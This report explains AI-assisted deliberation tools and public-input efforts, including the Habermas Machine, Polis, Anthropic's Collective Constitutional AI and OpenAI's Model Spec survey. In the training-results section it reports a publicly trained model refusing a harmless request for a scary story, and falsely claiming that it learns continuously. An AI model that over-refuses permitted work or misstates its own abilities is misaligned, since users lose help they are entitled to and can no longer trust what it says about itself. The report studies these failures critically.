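**Aggregating.** The system combined the rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. Suppose five people discuss the platform gate, and the candidates are A (install it now), B (install it once it has a manual release) and C (do not install it). Two people rank them A, B, C; one ranks them B, A, C; and two rank them C, B, A. Only one person puts B first, but B wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. If no candidate beats all the others, the method compares the strength of the majorities. Adding near-copies of a statement does not split its vote, which is useful when a model has written dozens of similar drafts.

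The participants rated and ranked the leading statements themselves, then wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine used the original opinions, the winning statement and the criticisms to write new candidates, and repeated the process. The participants then chose between the original winner and the revised one. The whole procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

### What the experiments found

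Tessler and colleagues tested the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

People endorsed the machine's statements more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length, an average of 126 words against 105 for the human mediators' statements. Outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. People may therefore prefer a machine's statement even when it is no better at representing those who disagree. The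 human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional.

Participants in the three main experiments preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put effort into criticising the original. To check, the researchers asked another 245 people to write criticisms and then gave them some statements that used the criticisms and some that did not. The groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

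The researchers also measured how far the statements reflected each side of a dispute. They used an embedding model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and calculated the weight of the minority's position in each statement. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its position had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the revision moved the statements slightly closer to the minority.

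This is good evidence that the criticisms helped the smaller side. But "minority" here means the one or two people in a group of five who disagreed with the rest on a yes-or-no question. A statement can move towards their position without including their best argument. The measurement does not show what would happen to a warning from one person among 10,000.

People's own opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions where people disagreed, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. In the first main experiment, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from mediation rather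 than AI.

In April and May 2023, the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and there was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of them. For example, the share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, they heard no experts and received no factual briefing.

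### Criticisms of the Habermas Machine

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine looks for common ground but does not inform anyone. If five people wrongly believe that the platform gate opens automatically in a power cut, the machine could turn that belief into a clear statement that all five endorse. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it does not check facts and recommend using it within a larger process.

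Others question the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Volpe adds that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing the training data, target and voting rule already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for.

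Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This defence is reasonable, since "we disagree about cost, but all want a manual release" would be useful to a minister. But the system selects for endorsement, and a vague statement that avoids the dispute might get more endorsement than one that describes it.

In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that designers have to make choices about fairness. An earlier version of the system could weigh everyone equally or consider only the person who disliked the statement most. The researchers see an advantage in a separate voting rule because people can inspect and change it. The language model's predictions are harder to inspect. If the model wrongly predicts what wheelchair users want, the statements they would have preferred may never reach the shortlist, even though the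 voting rule treats every predicted ranking equally.

CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The Habermas Machine largely bypasses these relationships, because participants write in private and never meet. Writing in private protects quieter people from being talked over, but reading a balanced paragraph about wheelchair access may teach someone less than spending an hour with a wheelchair user.

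No independent team appears to have published a replication of the main experiments. The original system ran on Chinchilla, a language model that is now very old, and was tested with groups of no more than five. Tessler and colleagues expect the method to work with hundreds of people because newer models can process far more text. Even so, AI saves time for the mediator but not for the participants. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants in such systems must still read, write and return as the discussion develops.

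### Giving each group its share of the statements

A large group may need several statements to express its disagreements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) describes a method for writing a short list of statements that represents groups of people in proportion to their size. The method builds on work on platforms such as Polis, where participants vote on one another's statements, but also lets an AI model write new ones.

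The method uses a language model to predict how strongly a person would agree with any given statement and to write a statement that a given set of people would strongly agree with. An algorithm decides which task to request and uses the results to build the list.

Suppose 100 people respond to the consultation on the platform gate and the ministry wants five statements, so each should represent 20 people. Sixty respondents mainly want to prevent falls, 20 use wheelchairs and find the opening too narrow, and 20 object to the cost. If the ministry chose the five statements with the most support, all five could be about falls.

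The algorithm first looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate highly, making the lowest of their 20 ratings as high as possible. It assigns the statement to those 20 people, sets them aside, and repeats the search among the other 80. After five rounds, the list would have three statements about falls, one about the width of the opening and one about the cost.

The formal guarantee is called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the algorithm assigns each statement to n/k people. The list meets the condition unless some group of at least n/k people would all rate another statement at or above some level and all rate their assigned statements below that level. The five statements about falls would fail this test. All 20 wheelchair users might rate a statement about the narrow opening 5 out of 5, but rate their assigned statements only 2.

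The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not only those already on a list, which is an important improvement on a fixed questionnaire. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up paper, describes how the earlier work produced five statements intended to represent Americans' views on personalised chatbots.

The guarantee depends on the language model making accurate predictions and finding the best statements. It also protects only groups above a certain size. With 10,000 responses and five statements, that size is 2,000, so the 300 wheelchair users in the earlier example could be left out. They would qualify if the list had 34 statements, which at 25 words each would take only 850 words. The engineer's warning would be guaranteed a place only if the ministry allowed one statement for each of the 10,000 respondents.

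## Letting the public vote on rules for AI models

Generative social choice uses a language model to write statements and predict who would agree with them. On Polis, an open-source platform, people write the statements and vote on them themselves. In 2023 Anthropic used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, and then trained a model on the result.

### How Polis measures agreement

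A Polis participant sees one short statement at a time, such as "Every platform gate should have a manual release", and votes agree, disagree or pass. Participants can also add statements for others to vote on. The software places people on a two-dimensional map so that those who vote alike are close together, then divides the map into clusters called opinion groups.

A statement could win a large overall majority even though one group strongly opposes it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* sets out the score that Polis uses to find statements that every group tends to accept:

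consensus = product, over all groups, of (agrees in the group + 1) ÷ (votes in the group + 2)

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps the estimate closer to 1/2 when there are few votes. If nobody in a group has voted, the estimate is 1/2, and if two people have voted and both agreed, it is 3/4 instead of 1.

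Suppose 1,000 people vote on the platform gate, and the software finds one group of 800 and another of 200.

| Statement | Group of 800 | Group of 200 | Everyone | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the gate at every station now | 760 agree (95%) | 40 agree (20%) | 80% | 0.19 |
| Every gate should have a manual release | 600 agree (75%) | 150 agree (75%) | 75% | 0.56 |

The first statement is more popular overall, but its score is only 761/802 × 41/202, or 0.19. The second scores 601/802 × 151/202, or 0.56, because both groups support it.

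The ranking depends on how the software groups people. If it had put all 1,000 people in one group, the first statement would have won by 0.80 to 0.75. The ranking protects a minority only if the software puts that minority in its own group. If 30 wheelchair users vote like their neighbours on most statements, the software will probably put them in the group of 800, where their opposition to one statement would barely lower its score. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examines how the software's developer and the convening organisation, as well as the participants, shaped 119 Polis conversations.

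Unlike people in a deliberative poll, the engineer who knows about the lock could add her own statement. But most voters would not know whether the gate locks shut in a power cut, so they would probably pass. A pass counts as a vote but not as agreement, so her warning would get a low score. Polis is better suited to finding shared values than facts that only one person knows.

### Collective Constitutional AI

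Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a document that describes how they should behave. In 2023 this was a list of 58 principles that the company's employees had chosen. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote the list. This section draws on Anthropic's October 2023 blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, and the paper of the same name by Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024).

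A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the company did not track it. The team admitted only people who said they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilots without this filter had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

The filter produced a sample of Americans who were already following AI, so it is less informative about people who might encounter AI without having chosen to. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but far more people hear of a product than read about and discuss it.

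The team started the conversation with 21 example statements, called seed statements. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 votes per person. Polis found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 people before the team removed invalid participants.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

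The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements under rules agreed in advance. It removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant, too badly phrased to understand or technically impossible, and those about a product's features rather than its values. Where it could, it edited a statement instead of removing it, changing "Never sexually harass", for example, to "The AI should never sexually harass users." After moderation, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of the total.

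Some of the removals were debatable. The moderators excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. But whether an AI system should inform on its users is a question of values, and it now matters in practice because models work as agents that can send messages. The moderators also excluded a proposal to bar people with criminal records from using AI.

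The team ranked the statements by consensus and kept the highest-scoring ones until it had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. It matched that number to make the two documents comparable and to reduce the risk of training problems. As a result, the number of ideas in the company's constitution determined how much agreement a public statement needed to be included.

The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. With two groups, a statement needed about 85% agreement in each to reach it. A statement that 80% of each group supported would have scored 0.64 and been left out. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell short.

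Some of the rejected statements had little support, such as a proposal that AI should be an ordained minister. Others divided the groups. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Neither qualified, so the public constitution gives no guidance on this conflict.

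*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. The consensus score partly addresses this objection, since it let the smaller group block a statement that the larger one liked. But neither group could add a principle that mattered to its own members if the other group disagreed.

Three people independently combined similar statements, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The team rewrote the combined statements as instructions for comparing two chatbot responses, because Anthropic's training method requires that form.

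Readers can follow a single statement through both steps in the published record. One participant wrote that the AI "should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans." The team merged this with two statements about controlling and ruling humans into one saying that the AI should never do these things "or try to do so". The final principle is "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans."

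The merged version referred to trying instead of ambition, and the final version mentioned neither. A participant worried about what an AI system wants might not accept a principle about what it does. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, includes a principle against showing a desire for power. The translation also turned an absolute rule into a comparison, so if both responses try to control the user, the principle only favours the one that does so less.

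Merging also removed evidence of what people cared about most. Anthropic's constitution repeats some ideas, and the word "harmless" appears six times. Repetition gives an idea more influence because the training applies each principle separately. The team kept the repetition in Anthropic's version but removed repetition from the public's version, so that ideas would not gain weight merely because several people had submitted them. It also gave every public principle the same weight, so "Choose the response that is more convenient" counted as much as the principle against torture.

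### How much of the public's text was new

Huang and colleagues estimated that about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides, and being accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's tended to describe behaviour to avoid.

Part of the overlap comes from the team's seed statements. The team had based seven of the 21 on Anthropic's constitution, and at least five of those seven reappear, in whole or in part, among the public's 75 principles. Anthropic's blog post gives two examples of public principles similar to its own, and one of them, about respecting human rights to freedom and equality, has almost the same wording as a seed statement the team had adapted from Anthropic's text.

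Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because participants voted on so many other statements. Participants did vote for the seeds, and might have proposed the same ideas unprompted, but the overlap is weak evidence that the public independently arrived at half of Anthropic's principles.

### Training a model on the result

Anthropic used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model writes two responses to a prompt and another model judges which better fits a given principle. Anthropic used many of these judgements to train a scoring system, then trained the chatbot to give responses that score well. The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

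Keeping everything else the same made the comparison fair, but it also limited the effect of the public's principles. Both models used the same prompts, and few of these may have been relevant to some of the public principles. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake" that it noticed too late. A principle about disabled users, for example, has little effect if very few prompts involve disability.

Anthropic also had to adjust the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. The first models answered the greeting "hey" by apologising for their previous responses. Staff fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. Participants did not vote on this decision, although it affects a chatbot's character at least as much as many of the 75 principles do.

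The two finished models were about equally capable. On a broad test of knowledge, the public model scored 72.3% and Anthropic's scored 72.4%. On school-level mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The team tested whether each model relied on stereotypes when a question did not contain enough information to answer. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, race and disability. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small. The team trained only one model on each constitution, so it is uncertain how much the result would vary with repeated training.

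Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report that Anthropic's version scored 22 Elo points higher, which means raters would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons. They call this difference only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's earlier blog post reported no significant difference.

In a test based on opinion surveys, both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for impartiality, so a model that followed its rules would give fewer opinions, and its answers would match the public's less closely.

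None of these tests measured whether the model obeyed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Huang and colleagues instead give some examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the other said it had no view on such claims.

Two other examples show how a popular rule can go wrong. The public constitution favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and said it learned continuously. The other model correctly answered that its training had fixed what it knew. The public constitution's several principles about truthfulness did not prevent this. Another of its principles favours the "least scary" response, and the public model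 refused a user's request for a scary story. Whoever proposed that rule may only have wanted the AI itself not to be frightening.

### What outsiders can check

The public record is far better than the one for Canada's AI strategy. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published the Polis report, the raw and cleaned data, and the scoring code. They also published both constitutions, the seed statements and a table of the mergers. An outsider can look up a rejected statement, recalculate its score, or see what the constitution would have contained with a lower threshold.

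The record has a few faults. For example, in the paper's table of mergers, the entry for a principle about accepting all types of people lists the wrong statements. They were copied from an entry about asking users for clarification, so readers have to check the data to find out what participants wrote.

An outsider can verify that a principle reflects the votes, but verifying that the model learned it is much harder. The published code produces a constitution but doesn't train a model on it, and Anthropic doubts that its own team could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method.

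### Adding language models to Polis

People moderated, merged and rewrote the statements in the 2023 experiment, and doing this for a million statements would be slow. Anthropic had already worked with the Polis team to study whether a language model could help. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Small and colleagues describe pilot experiments in which Claude helped with tasks such as moderating conversations and summarising their results. They found the summaries promising but limited by how much text Claude could take in at once, and they warned that these uses carried risks.

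That limit matters less for newer models, which can process far more text. Summarising statements and removing them carry different risks, because a participant can compare a bad summary with the published votes, but a statement that a model wrongly removes never receives any votes.

OpenAI has since tested language models on similar work, as part of its own attempt to collect public views.

### OpenAI's survey and its Model Spec

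OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of a constitution, describes how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

Each participant reviewed five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, rather than voting on rules. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good answer. This avoided a weakness of the Polis process, in which people might agree that an AI system should be "fair" but disagree about what a fair answer looks like. However, OpenAI chose the requests, so participants could not raise subjects it had left out.

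OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences. The model may therefore have agreed with participants partly because of that training, not only because of the Spec.

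OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model alone looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer together. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. OpenAI says the researcher's method would not work with many more participants.

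The proposals then went through internal review. OpenAI's post announces that it adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, describes three of the decisions:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, despite substantial support, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
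- It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported, until it had done more research and product work.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for its refusal on political content, because participants considered one request at a time and had no particular reason to imagine someone sending a million tailored messages. OpenAI also published its reasons so that participants could dispute them, which Mendelson wants agencies to do when they reject a popular view. But it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It also states that public input is less likely to change its highest-level rules, which users and developers cannot override.

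### Reducing 15 criteria to four

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the criteria that survey participants had rated or written. Language models removed unclear, contradictory or irrelevant ones, which left around 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. The team released this full set and a short version, in which models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four per request that were highly rated and did not conflict with one another.

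One request was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. One criterion in the full list was that the model should stay neutral unless there was overwhelming evidence that the policy would help or harm the economy. The short version calls for thorough pros and cons but omits the exception for overwhelming evidence. Another request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. The full list includes a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that does not scold the user, but the short version omits both.

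Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on 140 of the requests by asking 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new answers. Individuals preferred the answer that the criteria scored higher a little over 60% of the time. The full list correctly predicted which of two answers had the better average ranking about 75% of the time, and the short version did so 76% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

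This is good evidence that four criteria can predict the average preference as well as 15 can. But an average can hide the loss of something only a few people care about, as with DeliberationBank's scores. Hitzig and colleagues recognise that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they published the full list partly so that others could study the disagreements.

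The process also made it harder for new ideas to gain support than it is on Polis. Participants could write their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated them. On Polis, a good suggestion from one person can win the support of hundreds.

### Whether public votes shape the rules now in use

As of December 2026, no major AI company appears to train its main models on a constitution that the public approved by vote, but public input has influenced some individual rules. Anthropic added one principle, on respect for disability rights, because of the 2023 experiment, according to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3. OpenAI's clarification about political content came from people's rankings of answers, although the company's staff decided whether to adopt it.

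Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them, which it introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). *Claude's Constitution* calls that document the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude and credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one of the writers, discussed the work in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). Anthropic does not appear to have put the text to a public vote.

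A long explanation would also be harder to vote on than a list. People can agree or disagree with "The AI should not lie" in a few seconds, but they need longer to judge an argument about when honesty should give way to kindness. They could approve or reject the whole document, which would reveal little about their views on its parts, or vote on extracts, which would separate the rules from their reasons.

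Anthropic now asks far more people about AI than it did in 2023, but it asks different questions. In June 2026 it published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, in which 64% feared job losses. Nearly 81,000 Claude users also took part in a study of how they use AI and what they want from it. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the research team uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour. This may give users real influence, but outsiders cannot trace that influence as they can trace a Polis statement to a principle. Users also differ from the public, which includes people who avoid AI or lose work because of it.

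OpenAI still presents public input as part of its plans. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it describes investing in methods such as its 2025 survey to help keep people in control of how AI behaves.

Critics want the public to have a say in larger decisions. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that a few executives and officials are making high-stakes choices about AI without political accountability, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. None of the 75 principles from 2023 concerns how fast a company should develop AI, because the team asked only how a chatbot should behave. Huang and colleagues recognised this limit and warned that their work could do harm if it distracted people from the need for public input into how AI companies are run.

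## Ways to keep the original texts in use

Polls and votes miss any point that their questions don't cover. An open consultation can collect such points, but they are useful only if someone reads the responses after a tool has sorted them. Some ways of doing this bring lost information to decision-makers. Others let respondents be heard more fully, or only leave an audit trail.

### Attaching a quotation to every label

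In 2025 the European Commission asked for evidence on its planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law covering practices such as addictive design and exploitative subscriptions. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues) describes software that labelled 4,322 of the 4,325 responses by topic and had to support each label with a quotation.

The software converts PDF attachments to text and splits them into paragraphs, but keeps answers typed into the web form whole. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, takes one paragraph or answer at a time, lists the topics it raises, and copies the shortest passage that supports each one. It uses seven topics from the Commission's plan where they fit and can add new ones. This produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations. When the team compared the quotations with the sources, allowing for small differences, 99.1% matched. The model may have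 invented some of the other 190 or so.

About 11% of the labels were for new topics, such as age verification and censorship by payment companies, which a fixed list would have missed. The model gave these topics 1,458 different names, many of them nearly identical, and the team merged them into 224. Anyone can see both lists on a public website and go from a count to the quotations behind it, then to the full response.

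A quotation shows that someone made a point, but not that the model found every other point in the response. The team has not yet systematically tested the quality of the topics. A short quotation can also mislead. For example, "The gate would prevent falls" could come word for word from a response that says "The ministry thinks the gate would prevent falls, but it would trap people in a fire."

Some text never reaches the model. The software scores each PDF paragraph, favouring long ones and penalising digits, and can skip those with low scores. An engineer's table of lock failures, for example, might score badly because it is mostly numbers. The software records what it skips, and Bertaglia and colleagues recommend checking some of the skipped paragraphs by hand.

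This method mainly provides an audit trail, which restores information only when someone follows the links. The team says that adapting the method to another consultation requires only new data and a rewritten prompt, but people also had to filter the attachments and review the rarer topic names.

### Reading a random sample

If a share p of the responses contains a point, the chance that a random sample of n responses misses it is

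(1 − p)^n

The table applies this to a consultation with 10,000 responses.

| Responses that make the point | Missed in 120 | Missed in 200 | Missed in 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100 (1%) | 30% | 13% | just under 5% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 89% | 82% | 74% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 99% | 98% | 97% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a point at least once, an official has to read about 3/p randomly chosen responses, where p is the share of responses that make the point. That is 300 responses for a point made in 1% of them and 3,000 for a point made in 0.1%. The approximation fails if there are 10,000 responses and only one makes the point, in which case the official would have to read 9,500.

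The Department for Transport built a calculator to help CAT users decide how many responses to read when they check the list of themes. Its analysts ran 200,000 simulations of a person reading a random sample of responses from a consultation, and recorded whether each sample contained at least 95% of the themes. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a sample will reach 95%, using features such as the number of responses and themes.

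In the department's example, a user has 5,000 responses, expects 15 themes, and assumes that each appears in at least 5% of responses. The calculator recommends reading 120. The simple formula gives a similar answer. If each theme appeared in exactly 5% of responses, independently of the others, reading 111 would give a 95% chance of seeing all 15. Users should continue past the recommended number if they are still finding new themes. Users reported taking an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, so reviewing 120 would take just over three hours.

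The calculator is useful for main themes, but its 5% assumption excludes any point that fewer than 250 of the 5,000 people mention. A random sample of 120 responses has a 30% chance of missing a point made by 50 people and a 98% chance of missing one made by a single person. Each respondent also has only a 2.4% chance of having their response read.

Reading everything can take less time than people expect. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) describes how a go-kart track's supporters used AI to help send 3,682 submissions to the City of Sydney. The operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. Reading that many words at a normal speed takes about 24 hours, so most of the 45 days would have to go on other work, such as recording and sorting. Software could do much of that work while two people read all the text in two or three days,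 though they would probably lose concentration.

Institutions will find it harder to read every submission in full if AI keeps increasing the number they receive. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible cases of such surges in 11 jurisdictions. They warn that fees and similar barriers are the quickest remedy but often make access less equal.

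### Choosing which other responses to read

Suppose an official has time to read 400 of the 10,000 responses on the platform gate. If the official picks all 400 at random, there is a 4% chance that they include the engineer's warning about the lock. If the official instead reads 200 picked at random and 200 that a tool has flagged as unusual or technical, and the tool has a 50% chance of flagging the warning, the chance of reading the warning rises to 51%.

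The random half is still necessary because it can reveal problems the tool was not set up to detect. Officials can also test the tool by reading a random sample of the responses it did not flag. If they read 299 and find no serious warning, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged responses contain one, though among 10,000 unflagged responses that could still be nearly 100.

The responses that CAT flags for technical expertise, personal experience or disability are good ones to read first. Those labelled "Other" are too, but only if the tool applies the label correctly. In the Scottish pilot, Consult missed most of the responses that human reviewers labelled "Other".

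Officials can also send expert submissions to specialists, as the Independent Water Commission did with long documents from organisations. Some experts may use the ordinary form and be overlooked, so officials could ask every respondent about relevant work or personal experience and use the answers to choose which responses to read.

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people read the responses that models interpret differently. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified 1,260 comments on a US proposal about what shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models identified support or opposition correctly more than 90% of the time. But all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments when they chose their own themes, and on 30% when they had to choose from 17 categories written by experts.

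For 21% of comments, models using the experts' list chose at least three different themes or disagreed about whether the writer supported the proposal. An agency could read those 266 comments instead of all 1,260. Without the list, it would have to read about 85% of the comments. However, the list can hide that a comment makes several points. One convenience-store worker wrote about both the burden on shops and wasted food, which are separate arguments even if every model picks the same category.

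In a smaller test, one person labelled 40 comments, then changed 21 of those labels after seeing the models' labels. Nine of the new labels expressed an idea that neither the person nor any model had included in the first round. Seeing other interpretations seems to have made the person reconsider the comments, though the test did not measure whether the new labels were better.

Najera and colleagues did not test whether the comments that the models labelled differently contained more important information than the rest. If all four models labelled the engineer's warning "safety", an official who used disagreement to choose what to read would have no reason to read it. Targeted reading restores lost information, but only the respondents picked by the selection rule get a hearing.

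### Giving ministers the respondents' own words

A minister could receive a selection of quotations instead of a written summary. Exact quotations preserve each person's wording, but a bad selection can still misrepresent the responses as a whole.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways to select opinions from discussions about protests. Between 105 and 307 Americans answered each question, then voted on a few of one another's answers. A model estimated how they would have voted on the rest.

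On the two most controversial questions, selecting the most popular opinions represented people about as well as a random selection, or worse. Methods that represent groups in proportion to their size left fewer people without a selected opinion they approved of, particularly when only two or three opinions were selected. A version that also avoided near-duplicates usually did best with such short lists. But no method was best on every measure, and Hafid and colleagues note that even the proportional methods could leave out a very original but unpopular opinion.

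*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes another aim, giving as many participants as possible at least one idea they approve of, and treats it as a separate meaning of representation from proportionality. This aim may suit a briefing better, because a minister does not need three quotations about preventing falls. Either approach needs votes, which most consultations do not collect, so a ministry would have to run a second round or have a model predict who would agree with each quotation.

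**A separate list of rare arguments** protects points that would do badly in a vote. It would also reduce the loss that Zhu and colleagues found when models summarised unusual opinions. Each entry could include a quotation, a link to the response, and an official's note on whether the point, if true, would change the proposal, but it would not need a count.

Even a list as long as the one CAT produced for each driving-test question would take a minister only a few minutes to read. Officials would first have to remove false alarms, but reading 300 short ones would take only around an hour. No published evaluation appears to have tested whether ministers act on such a list, but the list restores information more directly than any of the other methods so far.

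### Checking the labels and showing uncertainty

For a blind check, one person could label a random sample of 400 responses in about four hours, working at the pace of the advisers in Consult's 2024 test.

A sample of 400 responses is enough to test a tool on common themes, but not on rare ones. If 40% of responses contain a theme, the sample will include about 160 examples. If the tool finds 80% of these, its recall across the whole consultation is probably between 74% and 86%. But if only 1% of responses contain a theme, the sample will include about four examples. If the tool finds two, its true recall could be between 7% and 93%.

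CAT's confidence intervals assume that the labels are correct, so they leave out labelling errors. If a tool finds a theme in 33.8% of 10,000 responses when the true share is 40%, CAT's method would give an interval of about 32.9% to 34.7%. Some CAT users were unsure whether they had to publish the intervals. Users who publish them should explain this limitation.

Blind checks and intervals help officials decide how far to trust a count, but they don't restore the information the count leaves out. With these methods, only the few people whose responses are sampled get a hearing.

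### Publishing the responses

Publishing the original texts lets outsiders repeat the analysis, as researchers and journalists did in Canada. Outsiders can also ask questions that the institution did not. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), for example, used GPT-5 to match public comments with the obligations in Environmental Protection Agency rules.

To repeat an analysis exactly, outsiders also need the labels, prompts, model version and settings. Bertaglia and colleagues released their code and data, and their website displays the model settings. They recommend keeping the output of every step so that an outsider can find where a point disappeared.

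The format of the data also matters. Najera and colleagues found that the data service for Regulations.gov did not provide links to attachments, so they had to work out the pattern of the web addresses to download the files.

Publishing responses can also expose people. The audit samples released with *Who Gets Heeded?* identify comments only by public reference number and omit the text and sender information. An institution publishing responses for the first time has a harder task, because removing names may not be enough. A detailed account of an assault could identify the survivor, but deleting the details could remove what officials needed to know. Institutions could let respondents choose whether their responses are published, although outsiders would then have an incomplete set.

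Publishing the original texts creates an audit trail and gives respondents a public audience, but it does not ensure that a decision-maker reads the texts. It can still bring an overlooked argument into the decision if outsiders have time to find it before the institution decides.

### Letting respondents correct the record

Transport for London (TfL) removes names and contact details from responses before any AI processing, according to its *AI Public Disclosure Statement*. From March 2026, it may use the anonymised responses in trials of AI-assisted analysis. The AI sorts text into categories that analysts have defined, and its results are used alongside human analysis. The statement does not offer respondents a way to object or to see how the AI labelled what they wrote.

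Beth Simone Noveck argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy) that people should be able to contest how AI represents them. A ministry could send each respondent a link to the labels given to their response, the quotation taken from it and the draft summary, and allow two weeks for corrections. The engineer would then see that the ministry had filed her warning under "passenger safety". She is better placed than anyone to notice that the summary omitted the lock, and she could write back to say so.

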